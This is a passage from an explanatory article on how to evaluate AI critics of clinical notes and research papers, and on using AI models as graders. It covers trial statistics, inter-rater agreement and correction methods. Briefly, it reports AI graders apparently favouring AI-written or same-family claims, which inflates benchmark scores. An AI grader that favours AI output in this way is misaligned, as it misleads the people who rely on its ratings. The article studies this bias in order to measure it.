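| 2,000 clinical notes | The odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool |
| Antibiotic prescribing | No clear difference |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without, not a significant difference |

The alerts read well and clinicians' notes improved, but there was no clear benefit to patients. The strongest evidence of better decisions comes from those notes. NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre involved in the trial, therefore somewhat overstated the results in the title of its announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

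The trial also does not show that the tool was useless. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher), even though the raw rate was slightly higher. Because treatment rarely failed, even a large trial could easily miss a real benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.6%, a trial would need roughly 17,000 patients in each group, and more to account for each clinician treating many patients.

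Effects on patients also depend on what clinicians do with a critique, because they may ignore good critiques as well as bad ones. In the trial, clinicians followed the red alerts fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. Experts thought the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were justified only 28.4% of the time.

However, clinicians can't be relied on to filter out bad advice. The health workers in Abaluck and colleagues' study followed about a third of the AI's recommendations. They chose those that brought their plans closer to the physician's only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

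Measuring a critic's effects tests it together with the people who use it. A hospital needs this information before it buys a critic, but the information doesn't show a developer which claims were wrong. Experts can judge every claim in a text at far lower cost, but they may give high ratings to advice that sounds good but doesn't help in practice.

Between these two extremes, researchers can collect a missing fact about the patient. A laboratory test or a second examination can settle some claims, as in the Nigerian study. For the discharge letter, phoning the man to ask what happened when he last took penicillin would be more informative than adding ten more raters.

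## Critiques of research papers

No quick test, such as running a program or phoning a patient, can settle most claims about a research paper. Repeating an experiment to find out whether it needed another control group could take years, so researchers who study critiques of papers depend heavily on expert opinion.

### The study of 45 scientists

The most detailed evidence comes from a study Kim and colleagues published in May 2026. They chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. The journals had published the human reviews of each paper, and the authors had posted the version those reviewers read, so AI critics could work from the same text. The critics, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, could open the supplementary files, run the paper's code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites, where they might have found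 the human reviews. Newer versions of all three models were available by the time the study appeared.

The researchers split the human reviews into single claims by hand. Together with the AI critiques, this gave 2,960 claims. Each of the 45 scientists received a list of ten papers and picked those they felt qualified to judge. For each paper they picked, they answered three questions about every claim, on its correctness, significance and evidence, then named the best and the worst human reviewer.

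The 469 hours of work come to about seven minutes per rating, including the time to read the paper.

### Where the scientists agreed

A second scientist rated all the claims about 27 of the papers:

| Question | Who wrote the claim | Claims | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | Human | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| | AI | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Significant? | Human | 470 | 60.2% | 0.34 | 0.43 |
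| | AI | 273 | 59.3% | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Enough evidence? | Human | 353 | 83.9% | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| | AI | 230 | 94.3% | 0.29 | 0.94 |

Percent agreement on correctness is similar for human and AI claims, but kappa is about four times as high for AI claims. The published figures imply that both scientists rejected 25 of the AI claims and split on 42, while they both rejected 11 of the human claims and split on 87. So when one scientist rejected an AI claim, the other also rejected it 54% of the time, compared with 20% for a human claim. The difference between the kappas is about three standard errors, which somewhat overstates the evidence because claims about the same paper aren't independent.

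The form of the claims may explain part of the difference. Each AI claim had a heading that stated its main point, whereas some human claims had no clear main point. One of the study's examples asks whether the authors would recommend any of three methods from quantum chemistry. Two scientists who agree on the facts could still rate that question differently, one passing it as reasonable and the other failing it as unclear. AI critics may also make more blatant mistakes, which are easier to agree on.

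The scientists agreed least about significance. Kappa is lower for AI claims here, probably because the scientists gave most of them the top rating.

### How the AI critics compared with human reviewers

The table shows averages across papers. A "good" claim is correct, has the highest level of significance and comes with enough evidence.

| | Correct | Enough evidence | Good in all three respects |
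|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 89.7% | 36.2% |

All three AI critics made more false claims than the best human reviewer, but their correct claims were more often significant. Only GPT-5.2 had a significantly higher share of good claims than the best human.

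One or two raters per paper can support a comparison between critics, because each scientist judged all the critics of a paper and 45 scientists took part. GPT-5.2 led by 11.6 percentage points (95% interval 3.0 to 20.3). That interval treats the papers as independent, but each scientist produced 2.4 sets of ratings on average, and a scientist who likes AI critiques may favour them every time. If personal preferences caused half of the variation in the lead, the interval would run from roughly 0 to 23 points. The lead is therefore fairly secure against differences between individual scientists.

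The evidence for GPT-5.2's lower correctness is much weaker than the evidence for the other two critics', which have p-values of 0.003 and below 0.001. GPT-5.2's p-value is 0.046, so even a small allowance for personal preferences would make the difference non-significant.

### The limit of five claims

A more serious problem is that the AI critics could make at most five claims about each paper and were told to raise only significant flaws. Human reviewers also list typos, because authors want to hear about them. A reviewer who makes five excellent points and lists five typos therefore scores 50%, while a critic that makes only the five excellent points scores 100%.

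Kim and colleagues consider the limit a stricter test for the AI critics. For a score based on shares, however, it is more likely an advantage. Dividing the published totals by the number of sets of ratings gives a different picture:

| | Claims per review | Good claims per review |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 10.4 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Lowest-rated human | 7.6 | 2.2 |

By this count, GPT-5.2 was about level with the worst human reviewer, but the count puts GPT-5.2 at a disadvantage because it could make at most five good claims. The scientists' overall verdicts fall between the two measures. They rated GPT-5.2 as equal to or better than the best human reviewer in 48.6% of their judgements, and the worst in 73.4%. So in slightly more than half of the judgements they preferred the best human's review as a whole, although it had a smaller share of good claims than GPT-5.2's.

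Without the five-claim limit, the AI critics might have added weaker claims, lowering their share of good ones. There is some evidence against this. When the researchers allowed a later model, GPT-5.4, fifteen claims instead of five, its share of good claims stayed at about 95%, though AI graders rather than scientists judged them. A fairer comparison would also ask the human reviewers for their five most important points, or set no limit for anyone and report the numbers of good and false claims.

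### Labels and training

The scientists could also see from the labels on the rating sheets which critiques came from AI systems. The intervals above don't account for any average bias for or against AI. A bias that changed the verdict on one in nine AI claims would be as large as GPT-5.2's whole lead.

Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers*, tried to keep their raters blind. Their 40 annotators, all experienced researchers in natural language processing, checked each sentence of the reviews and marked the deficient ones, such as those that were factually wrong or gave no support for a criticism. Two annotators worked on each paper independently, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. They marked 14.0% of sentences in AI reviews as deficient and 6.3% in human reviews. The AI models, such as GPT-4, are long out of date, but the study design is still useful.

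Du and colleagues hid the source of the AI reviews by giving them to a separate group of annotators, who were not told that an AI system had written them. The two percentages therefore come from different raters, and part of the gap could be a difference in strictness. They also cover different sets of papers, 20 for the AI reviews and 100 for the human ones. Kim and colleagues had the same scientists judge both kinds of critique, but the scientists could tell them apart. A study can keep the raters the same and still hide the source by putting all critiques into one layout and giving each rater an unlabelled mixture.

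Kim and colleagues held no training or calibration session, in which raters practise on the same examples and discuss their differences, but they asked the scientists to get in touch with questions. Some of the disagreement about significance may therefore come from raters reading the scale differently. For instance, a typo counts as "marginally significant" but a "very minor" issue counts as "not significant", which isn't obvious.

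Calibration is practical even for large groups of raters. *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya et al., 2026) describes a university course in which instructors grade students' reviews of research proposals on 24 criteria. The instructors learn the criteria before they start and discuss difficult cases in calibration sessions. A short session for scientists could at least settle matters of form, such as how to rate a claim that is really a question.

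### AI errors that raters can miss

The 45 scientists also wrote comments, 260 of which described a weakness of the AI critics. The most common were these:

| Weakness | Comments | What a rater needs in order to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the norms of the field | 54 | Experience in the same subfield |
| Demands that are too harsh or outside the paper's scope | 46 | A sense of what one paper can reasonably do |
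| Calling something missing that is in the paper | 37 | A full reading of the paper and its supplements |
| Repeating another AI critic's claims | 28 | All the critiques of the paper |
| Vague or wordy criticism | 24 | Only the critique |

The table counts only the errors that the scientists noticed and chose to mention, so the ones that are hardest to notice are probably more common than it shows.

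When an AI critic ignores a field's norms, its claims are usually still accurate by general standards. For example, one critic asked for details that particle physicists at CERN don't normally publish, and a physicist from another subfield might well have approved the criticism. But specialists can be too protective of their field's habits, and an outsider may be right that a common practice is bad. It would help to ask raters separately whether a claim is true, whether the field expects what the critic asks for, and whether the field should expect it.

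The form in Kim and colleagues' study combined these questions. They report that three weaknesses, including a poor grasp of a subfield's conventions, account for most of the claims that scientists marked incorrect. Yet they describe claims that show a poor grasp of conventions as typically accurate in content. Some scientists seem to have used "not correct" to mean "true but inappropriate". Others could have marked the same claim "correct" and "not significant", which would count as a disagreement about correctness even if their opinions were identical.

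False claims that a paper leaves something out need a different remedy. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on future air quality in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models. The scientist who rated the claim pointed to lines 489–496, which describe the correction. A rater can reject such a claim as soon as they find the relevant passage, but has to read everything before accepting it. The manuscripts averaged 8,820 words, and one paper came with 129 supplementary files. At seven minutes per rating, some scientists must have accepted false claims of this kind because they hadn't found the passage.

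Majority voting works badly when a critique wrongly claims that a paper omits something. Suppose that each of three raters independently has a 60% chance of finding the relevant passage. A majority finds it 65% of the time, but at least one rater finds it 94% of the time. Organisers should therefore ask anyone who rejects a claim of omission to give the passage's location, and let a single correct location overrule the other votes.

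Judging each claim separately hides repetition. If three AI critics make the same good point, it counts as three good claims, although the paper's authors learn only one thing. In the study, about 21% of pairs of claims from two different AI critics made the same criticism, compared with about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers.

Some of the AI critics' strengths are also hard to rate. Scientists praised the critics 28 times for inspecting a paper's code. In one case, GPT-5.2 used the code to show that a paper described its central formula inconsistently. The scientist who rated this claim was impressed, and added that they did not regularly read code because it takes too long. Raters who don't read the code may approve false claims about it just as readily as true ones.

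### Authors as raters

Authors know their own paper better than any outside rater, so they can immediately locate material that a critique wrongly describes as missing. They already have to read the critiques, so collecting their opinions takes little extra effort.

In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) collected opinions of AI-generated reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. A system based on GPT-5 wrote one review of each of 22,977 papers. Authors and committee members saw this review, labelled as AI-generated, alongside at least two human reviews. In a voluntary survey, they rated their agreement with statements about individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. The organisers received 5,834 responses, including 3,075 from authors.

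Respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The largest differences were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points that the respondent had not considered (0.61). But respondents also thought the AI reviews overemphasised minor issues more (0.38) and made more technical errors (0.22). Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

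These results are weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of responses. Authors gave only 575 responses about AI reviews, which cover at most 2.5% of the papers. Authors who were delighted or annoyed were probably more likely to reply.

The overall differences also compare ratings from different mixes of authors and committee members. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rated every review half a point lower than committee members did, and nobody preferred either kind of review, the AI reviews would still score 0.18 points higher. The separate results for authors and for committee members avoid this problem and deserve more weight.

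Authors also have a stake in the outcome. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors gave higher scores to reviews that recommended accepting their paper. At AAAI-26, the AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, so no author could resent one for recommending rejection. This may partly explain why authors favoured the AI reviews more than committee members did.

Committee members had less at stake, and their answers were more mixed. Of those who responded about AI reviews, 46.6% agreed that the review raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% of respondents said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, compared with the 53.9% who called the AI reviews useful. A review can be useful without changing anyone's mind, for example by confirming a doubt.

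Authors' formal replies to reviewers, known as rebuttals, are no substitute for independent ratings. Du and colleagues chose not to rely on them because authors may overstate their contributions, accept a bad criticism to please the reviewer, or reply only to the listed weaknesses. Authors are most useful for questions of fact. If they say that a claim is false and give a page number, a neutral rater can check it in a minute. Someone other than the authors should judge whether the claim is significant.

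### Why human reviews are a poor answer key

Many studies don't use expert ratings and instead check whether an AI critic makes the same claims as the human reviewers. This assumes that the human reviews list most of what is wrong with a paper. In Kim and colleagues' data, however, only about a quarter of one reviewer's claims had a counterpart in another's review, so even an excellent reviewer would score only about 26% when graded against another reviewer's claims. Only 43.8% of the claims concerned a part of the paper that the other reviewer also criticised.

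The exact figures are uncertain because an AI model matched the claims. It classified 6.0% of the pairs of claims from two human reviewers as making the same criticism. The researchers lowered this to 3.4% to allow for false matches, but they based that correction on three errors in 94 test pairs. With one error, the corrected figure would have been 5.7%. At all three percentages, human reviewers mostly make different criticisms.

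Matching a human review is also a poor sign that an AI claim is correct. About 26% of the AI claims had no counterpart in any human review, and scoring against an answer key made from those reviews would count them all as false alarms, like the unlisted bugs in code. The scientists rated 82% of these claims as correct, compared with 84% of the claims that had a counterpart. The claims without a counterpart were somewhat less likely to be good in all three respects (48% against 55%). A critic would also get credit under such a key for repeating the reviewers' mistakes.

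Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, note that there is no true gold standard for judging human reviews. They measure features of the text instead, such as how many changes a reviewer requests and how often the reviewer refers to a specific section or line. These measures need no answer key, but they can't detect errors, so a reviewer who cites line 489 and misreads it gets the same credit as one who understands it.

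Decisions to accept or reject a paper are also an unreliable answer key. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. Kim and colleagues report that one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021). The committees disagreed on only 26% of all the papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021, because they agreed on many rejections.

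These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. If the committees had chosen at random, each would have rejected about three quarters of the other's choices. They agreed more often than that, but kappa is only about 0.33. If we treat kappa as a rough measure of one committee's reliability, the Spearman–Brown formula suggests that a reliability of 0.8 would take about eight committees per paper. Even a critic with perfect judgement would often disagree with a single committee. And a critic that predicts the decision correctly may do so for the wrong reasons, since two reviews can recommend rejection while making entirely different claims.

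Planted errors make a better answer key if they matter. To test the AAAI-26 system, Biswas and colleagues had an AI model insert 783 errors into versions of 120 published papers. The system detected 64% of them, compared with 43% for the same kind of model given a single instruction. Two people independently checked 35 of the errors and agreed on 31, a kappa of about 0.74. That is far higher than the 0.31 for significance in Kim and colleagues' study, but 35 errors is a small sample.

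Expert raters agreed that nine of the 35 planted errors were too minor to mention in a review. Six out of seven errors of correctness were worth raising, but only three out of seven errors of presentation were. A good reviewer might notice a trivial error and leave it out, and this test would count that as a failure. Experts should therefore check that each planted error is worth raising before the test begins. They need to do this only once per error, however many critics the study compares.

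## AI models as additional raters

Few studies can afford the ten or so expert ratings per claim that a reliable score takes, whereas AI models can supply almost any number of ratings cheaply. Organisers can use them in three ways, and each way relies on a different assumption:

| Use | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Replace an expert | The model's ratings are about as good as the expert's |
| Add a vote to a panel of experts | The model's errors differ from the experts' errors |
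| Extend a small expert sample to many critiques | The model makes the same kinds of error, equally often, on the sample and on the rest |

Researchers often defend all three uses by showing that a model agrees with experts about as often as experts agree with each other, but this is weaker evidence than it seems.

### The test on 908 claims

Kim and colleagues had three AI models rate the 908 claims about research papers that two scientists had already rated. The models had the same access to files, code and the web as the AI critics had. The table shows how often each rater matched the first scientist.

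| | Correctness | Significance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second scientist | 85.8% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9% | 56.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.0% | 56.9% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5% | 54.0% | 87.4% |

By percent agreement, Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better than a second expert on correctness and slightly worse on the other two questions. But a rater who called every claim correct would match the first scientist about 88.9% of the time, more often than either the model or the second expert. On the 779 claims where the two scientists agreed about correctness, that rater would match them 95% of the time, while the published figures imply about 93% for Claude Opus 4.7. The model is more useful than such a rater because it rejects some false claims, but percent agreement can't be used to tell whether it does so as well as an expert.

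The models also differed consistently from the scientists when judging significance. They agreed with each other on 85% to 89% of claims, but with either scientist on only 54% to 65%. Independent errors would not produce this pattern, so the models seem to share a standard of significance that differs from the scientists'. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the data do not show which standard is better.

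### Errors in GPT-5.4's ratings

Kim and colleagues list 54 claims where GPT-5.4 disagreed with both scientists about whether the claim was correct. Their agreement figures imply about 97, so the list may be incomplete. In 41 of the 54, GPT-5.4 rated as incorrect a claim that both scientists rated correct, typically because something in the paper partly answered the criticism. For example, a reviewer wanted a paper to report its sample sizes in one consistent place. GPT-5.4 rejected this criticism because the paper "usually" gave sample sizes in the text, but the reviewer was objecting to that inconsistency.

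In the other 13 cases it accepted a false claim, usually one written in precise technical language. One such claim was that a paper's method was mathematically impossible because of a well-known problem with relative abundance data. The problem is real, but the method dealt with it.

GPT-5.4 rated all the claims about a paper in one session, and its early judgements affected later ones. For example, one human review appeared to contain comments on a different paper, and once GPT-5.4 had concluded this, it also dismissed the comments that were about the right paper. Rating each claim in a new session would avoid the problem, but the model would have to read the paper again each time.

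If a model could predict which claims divide experts, organisers could send only those claims to a second rater. Kim and colleagues tested this with ten possible outcomes for each claim, such as "both call it correct but disagree on significance". Claude Opus 4.7 predicted the right outcome for 44.3% of claims, GPT-5.4 for 30.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 29.0%. The researchers compare these figures with 10% for random guessing, but always choosing the most common outcome would have been right for 32.8% of claims, which is better than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

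The study also reports that GPT-5.4 was stricter with human-written claims than with AI-written ones. The list of errors barely supports this. Humans wrote 29 of the 41 wrongly rejected claims, but they also wrote 63% of the claims that both scientists accepted, so about 26 would be expected anyway. There is better evidence in a separate experiment, in which GPT-5.4 filtered out weak claims from the reviews of 53 papers. The published averages imply these rates, with the scientists' ratings deciding which claims were good:

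| | Good claims kept | Other claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 58% | 36% |
| AI-written | 79% | 67% |

GPT-5.4 was more lenient towards AI-written claims whether they were good or not. As a result, filtering raised the share of good claims in the AI critiques only from 59% to 63%.

### PeerReview Bench

Kim and colleagues use AI graders in PeerReview Bench, an automatic test of AI critics on 78 of their 82 papers. *Precision* is the share of a critic's claims that an AI grader rates as good in all three respects. *Recall* is the share of the good human claims that the critic also makes. GPT-5.4 decides whether two claims match. The benchmark score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low.

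Scientists had already rated three of the critics, so their ratings provide a check on precision:

| | Good claims according to scientists | Good claims according to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The order is the same, but GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini 3.0 Pro grows from 10 points to 36. The estimate that about 95% of GPT-5.4's claims are good also comes from this benchmark, so it is probably much too high.

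AI graders may favour critics from their own model family. Kim and colleagues tested this by measuring how often each grader agreed with the scientists about its own family's claims. GPT-5.4 agreed with them on the correctness of 90.0% of GPT-5.2's claims, against 85.3% of all AI-written claims, but it agreed less often on significance (52.5% against 59.4%). Agreement is the wrong measure, because undue leniency and undue harshness both lower it. A better test is whether a grader overrates its own family's claims by more than it overrates others'. In the table above, the benchmark exceeds the scientists' figure by 29 points for GPT-5.2, 22 for Claude and 3 for Gemini. If a GPT model did the grading, favouritism could explain part of the gap for GPT-5.2, but not the gap for Claude.

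Recall has a different weakness. It uses human reviews as the answer key, so a critic gets no credit for a good point that the human reviewers missed.

### Correcting for a grader's known errors

If researchers know how often a grader makes each kind of error, they can correct the rates it reports. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the grader recognises, and *specificity* is the share of false cases that it rejects. The grader's "yes" answers include both the true cases it recognises and the false ones it lets through:

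observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Kim and colleagues corrected for GPT-5.4's errors when they used it to judge whether pairs of claims made the same criticism. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. If it labels 10% of pairs as matches, the corrected rate is (0.10 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1), or 8.1%. Out of 1,000 pairs, 81 would really match. GPT-5.4 would label 71 of those as matches, along with 29 of the other 919, which makes 100 in total.

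The correction is only as accurate as the two error rates, and the specificity estimate is based on just three errors. There could easily have been six by chance, and the corrected rate would then have been 4.5%.

A poor grader makes the problem much worse. When GPT-5.4 filtered AI-written claims, it kept 79% of the good ones and 67% of the rest, so its sensitivity was 79% and its specificity 33%. This makes the denominator of the formula 0.12, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of about eight points in the corrected rate.

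The error rates also have to come from the same kind of material as the claims being rated. GPT-5.4 kept 74% of the AI-written claims. Correcting that figure with its error rates for human-written claims would imply that about 170% of the AI-written claims were good.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction works for yes-or-no questions. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, also works for scores. Experts rate a small random sample of critiques, and an AI model rates the same sample and many more. The estimate of the experts' average is

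average AI rating of the large set + average of (expert rating − AI rating) in the sample

Suppose a model rates 5,000 critiques and gives them an average of 5.2. The model and a group of experts then both rate another 100, and the model's average is 5.1 while the experts' is 4.4. The model's ratings are 0.7 points too high on average, so subtracting 0.7 from 5.2 gives an estimate of 4.5 for the 5,000 critiques.

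This removes the model's average bias, whatever its cause. It adds more precision when the model's ratings follow the experts' more closely. The table applies when the AI and expert ratings are equally spread out. In the weighted version, researchers multiply the AI ratings by a weight that is smaller for a poorer model.

| Correlation between AI and expert ratings | Number of expert ratings that would be equally precise, plain version | Weighted version |
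|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 132 |
| 0.8 | 238 | 268 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the plain version is worse than using the 100 expert ratings alone. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI ratings would help only as much as about 33 more expert ratings. Good AI graders can reach higher correlations. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of AI systems on German legal problems, GPT-5.4-mini's grades for the solutions correlated at 0.76 with the average grade from human reviewers.

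The method treats the experts' ratings as correct, so it keeps any bias that the experts share. It also corrects only average scores, not the scores of individual critiques. To compare critics, researchers need experts to rate a sample of critiques from each one. On PeerReview Bench, for example, subtracting the same number of points from every critic's precision would leave GPT-5.2's inflated lead unchanged.

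### Repeated runs and panels of models

An AI model can give different ratings when it rates the same text twice. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three freely available models three times each on pairs of chatbot conversations. The most consistent model gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which includes more recent models, reports an average test–retest reliability of 0.943 for 16 AI judges on the same benchmark and 0.911 on a harder one. The two papers use different measures, but the newer models seem to be more consistent between runs.

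A model that rates consistently can still be wrong. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o rated surgeons' spoken feedback to trainees twice. Across the aspects of feedback rated, weighted kappa was 0.92 to 1.00 between the two runs, but only 0.54 to 0.79 between the model and human raters.

Averaging several runs removes only the errors that vary from run to run. When Haldar and Hockenmaier had models judge whether summaries matched their sources, a majority vote over three runs was one to three percentage points more accurate than a single run. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay grading, found that averaging made scores more stable but not more accurate. Two of the models it tested followed human scores equally well, but their scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points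 out of 1,000. Upgrading a model shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. Organisers should therefore record which model version they use and regularly have it re-rate a fixed set of critiques.

Using several different models helps less than their number suggests. In Kim and colleagues' data, the agreement figures imply that all three models gave the same verdict on correctness for 86% of the claims. A majority vote of the three would have matched Claude Opus 4.7's verdict on 97%. If organisers added all three models to a panel of two experts, the models would decide the majority on 86% of claims, whatever the experts thought, so it is safer to give the models one vote between them.

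Models can also miss a view that some experts hold. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 AI models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. One examiner read the grading rules differently from the other two on some answers, and none of the models reproduced that reading. This partly explains why a panel of three leading models agreed more closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77) than the examiners did (0.36).

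### Whether discussion makes AI graders more accurate

In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) had Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 grade transcripts of students' oral exams. Each model scored five aspects of an exam from 0 to 4, read the other two models' scores and reasons, and could then revise its own. After these revisions, the share of scores on which all three models agreed exactly rose from 29% to 74% among the first 36 students and from 49% to 86% among the next 37.

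The study does not show that accuracy rose. The average grades for the first group, out of 20, suggest that much of the change was simple convergence:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 16.3 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Claude | 13.0 | 13.9 |
| Average of the three | 14.3 | 14.3 |

During the discussion, Gemini and Claude each moved about 45% of the way towards the average of the other two models, and GPT-5 moved about a third of the way, which is roughly what splitting the difference would produce. Ipeirotis and Rizakos instead think the models responded to evidence, because Gemini, the most lenient model, moved furthest, but Gemini also started furthest from the others. If the panel was too strict or too lenient overall before the discussion, it was equally so afterwards. Individual students' grades may still have become more accurate, since the models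 cited passages from the transcripts when they changed a score.

The only comparison with human grades was informal. The instructor's grades were closest to those of Gemini, the most lenient model, but after reading the stricter models' evidence he accepted most of their lower scores. He may have noticed real mistakes, or the detailed quotations may have persuaded him. To find out, the researchers would need to have experts grade the exams without seeing the models' scores, then check whether the models came closer to those grades after discussion.

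### When an AI model may replace an expert

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a rule for deciding whether a model may replace human raters. It needs at least three raters and a random sample of 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, check whether the model or that rater comes closer to the remaining raters.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model is at least as close as the rater, and the share on which the rater is at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both.
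3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the rater's share, because human ratings cost more. The model beats the rater if its share is significantly higher than the result.
4. Do this for every rater, and correct for having run several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the hospital leaves out the pharmacist. Over 100 claims, the model is closer to the other experts on 20, the pharmacist is closer on 25, and they tie on 55. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 75% and the pharmacist's is 80%. With an ε of 0.2, the model has to beat only 60%, which it does significantly (p = 0.01, before the correction in step 4). With an ε of zero, it has to beat 80%, which it doesn't. The hospital should therefore choose ε before it sees the data, based on how much worse a rating it would accept to save money.

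The basic test can fail badly when most claims are correct. Suppose 11 of 100 claims are false and three experts each identify exactly those 11. A model that calls every claim correct ties with each expert on 89 claims and loses on 11. The model therefore scores 89% against each expert's 100%, but an ε of 0.2 reduces the experts' score to 80%. The model beats all three experts although it finds none of the false claims. Calderon and colleagues offer a variant for unbalanced labels, which studies of critiques will usually need.

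The test, like the Dawid–Skene method, rewards agreement with the majority, so a model that overlooks the same drug interactions as two doctors scores higher than a pharmacist who notices them. The test doesn't use reference errors, which would reveal this problem.

In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, at least one model passed the test on nine of ten datasets. But they tried six models and four ways of prompting them, and the best of many attempts is more likely to pass by luck than a single attempt. A hospital should choose its model and prompt first, then run the test on new data.

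A model that passes the test on one kind of text may fail it on another. In *BenGER*, GPT-5.4-mini passed a single-expert version of the test on human-written solutions but failed it on AI-written ones. A model meant to rate AI-generated critiques therefore has to pass the test on AI-generated critiques.

The original test was designed for studies where the same people rate every item, which rarely happens when experts choose documents in their own field. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each item, replaces one with the model's rating, and checks that agreement among the ratings does not fall by more than a set margin. About 100 items were often enough. Models passed in about half of the set-ups with real data, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task. This version also relies on agreement, so it too can pass a model that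 shares the experts' blind spots.
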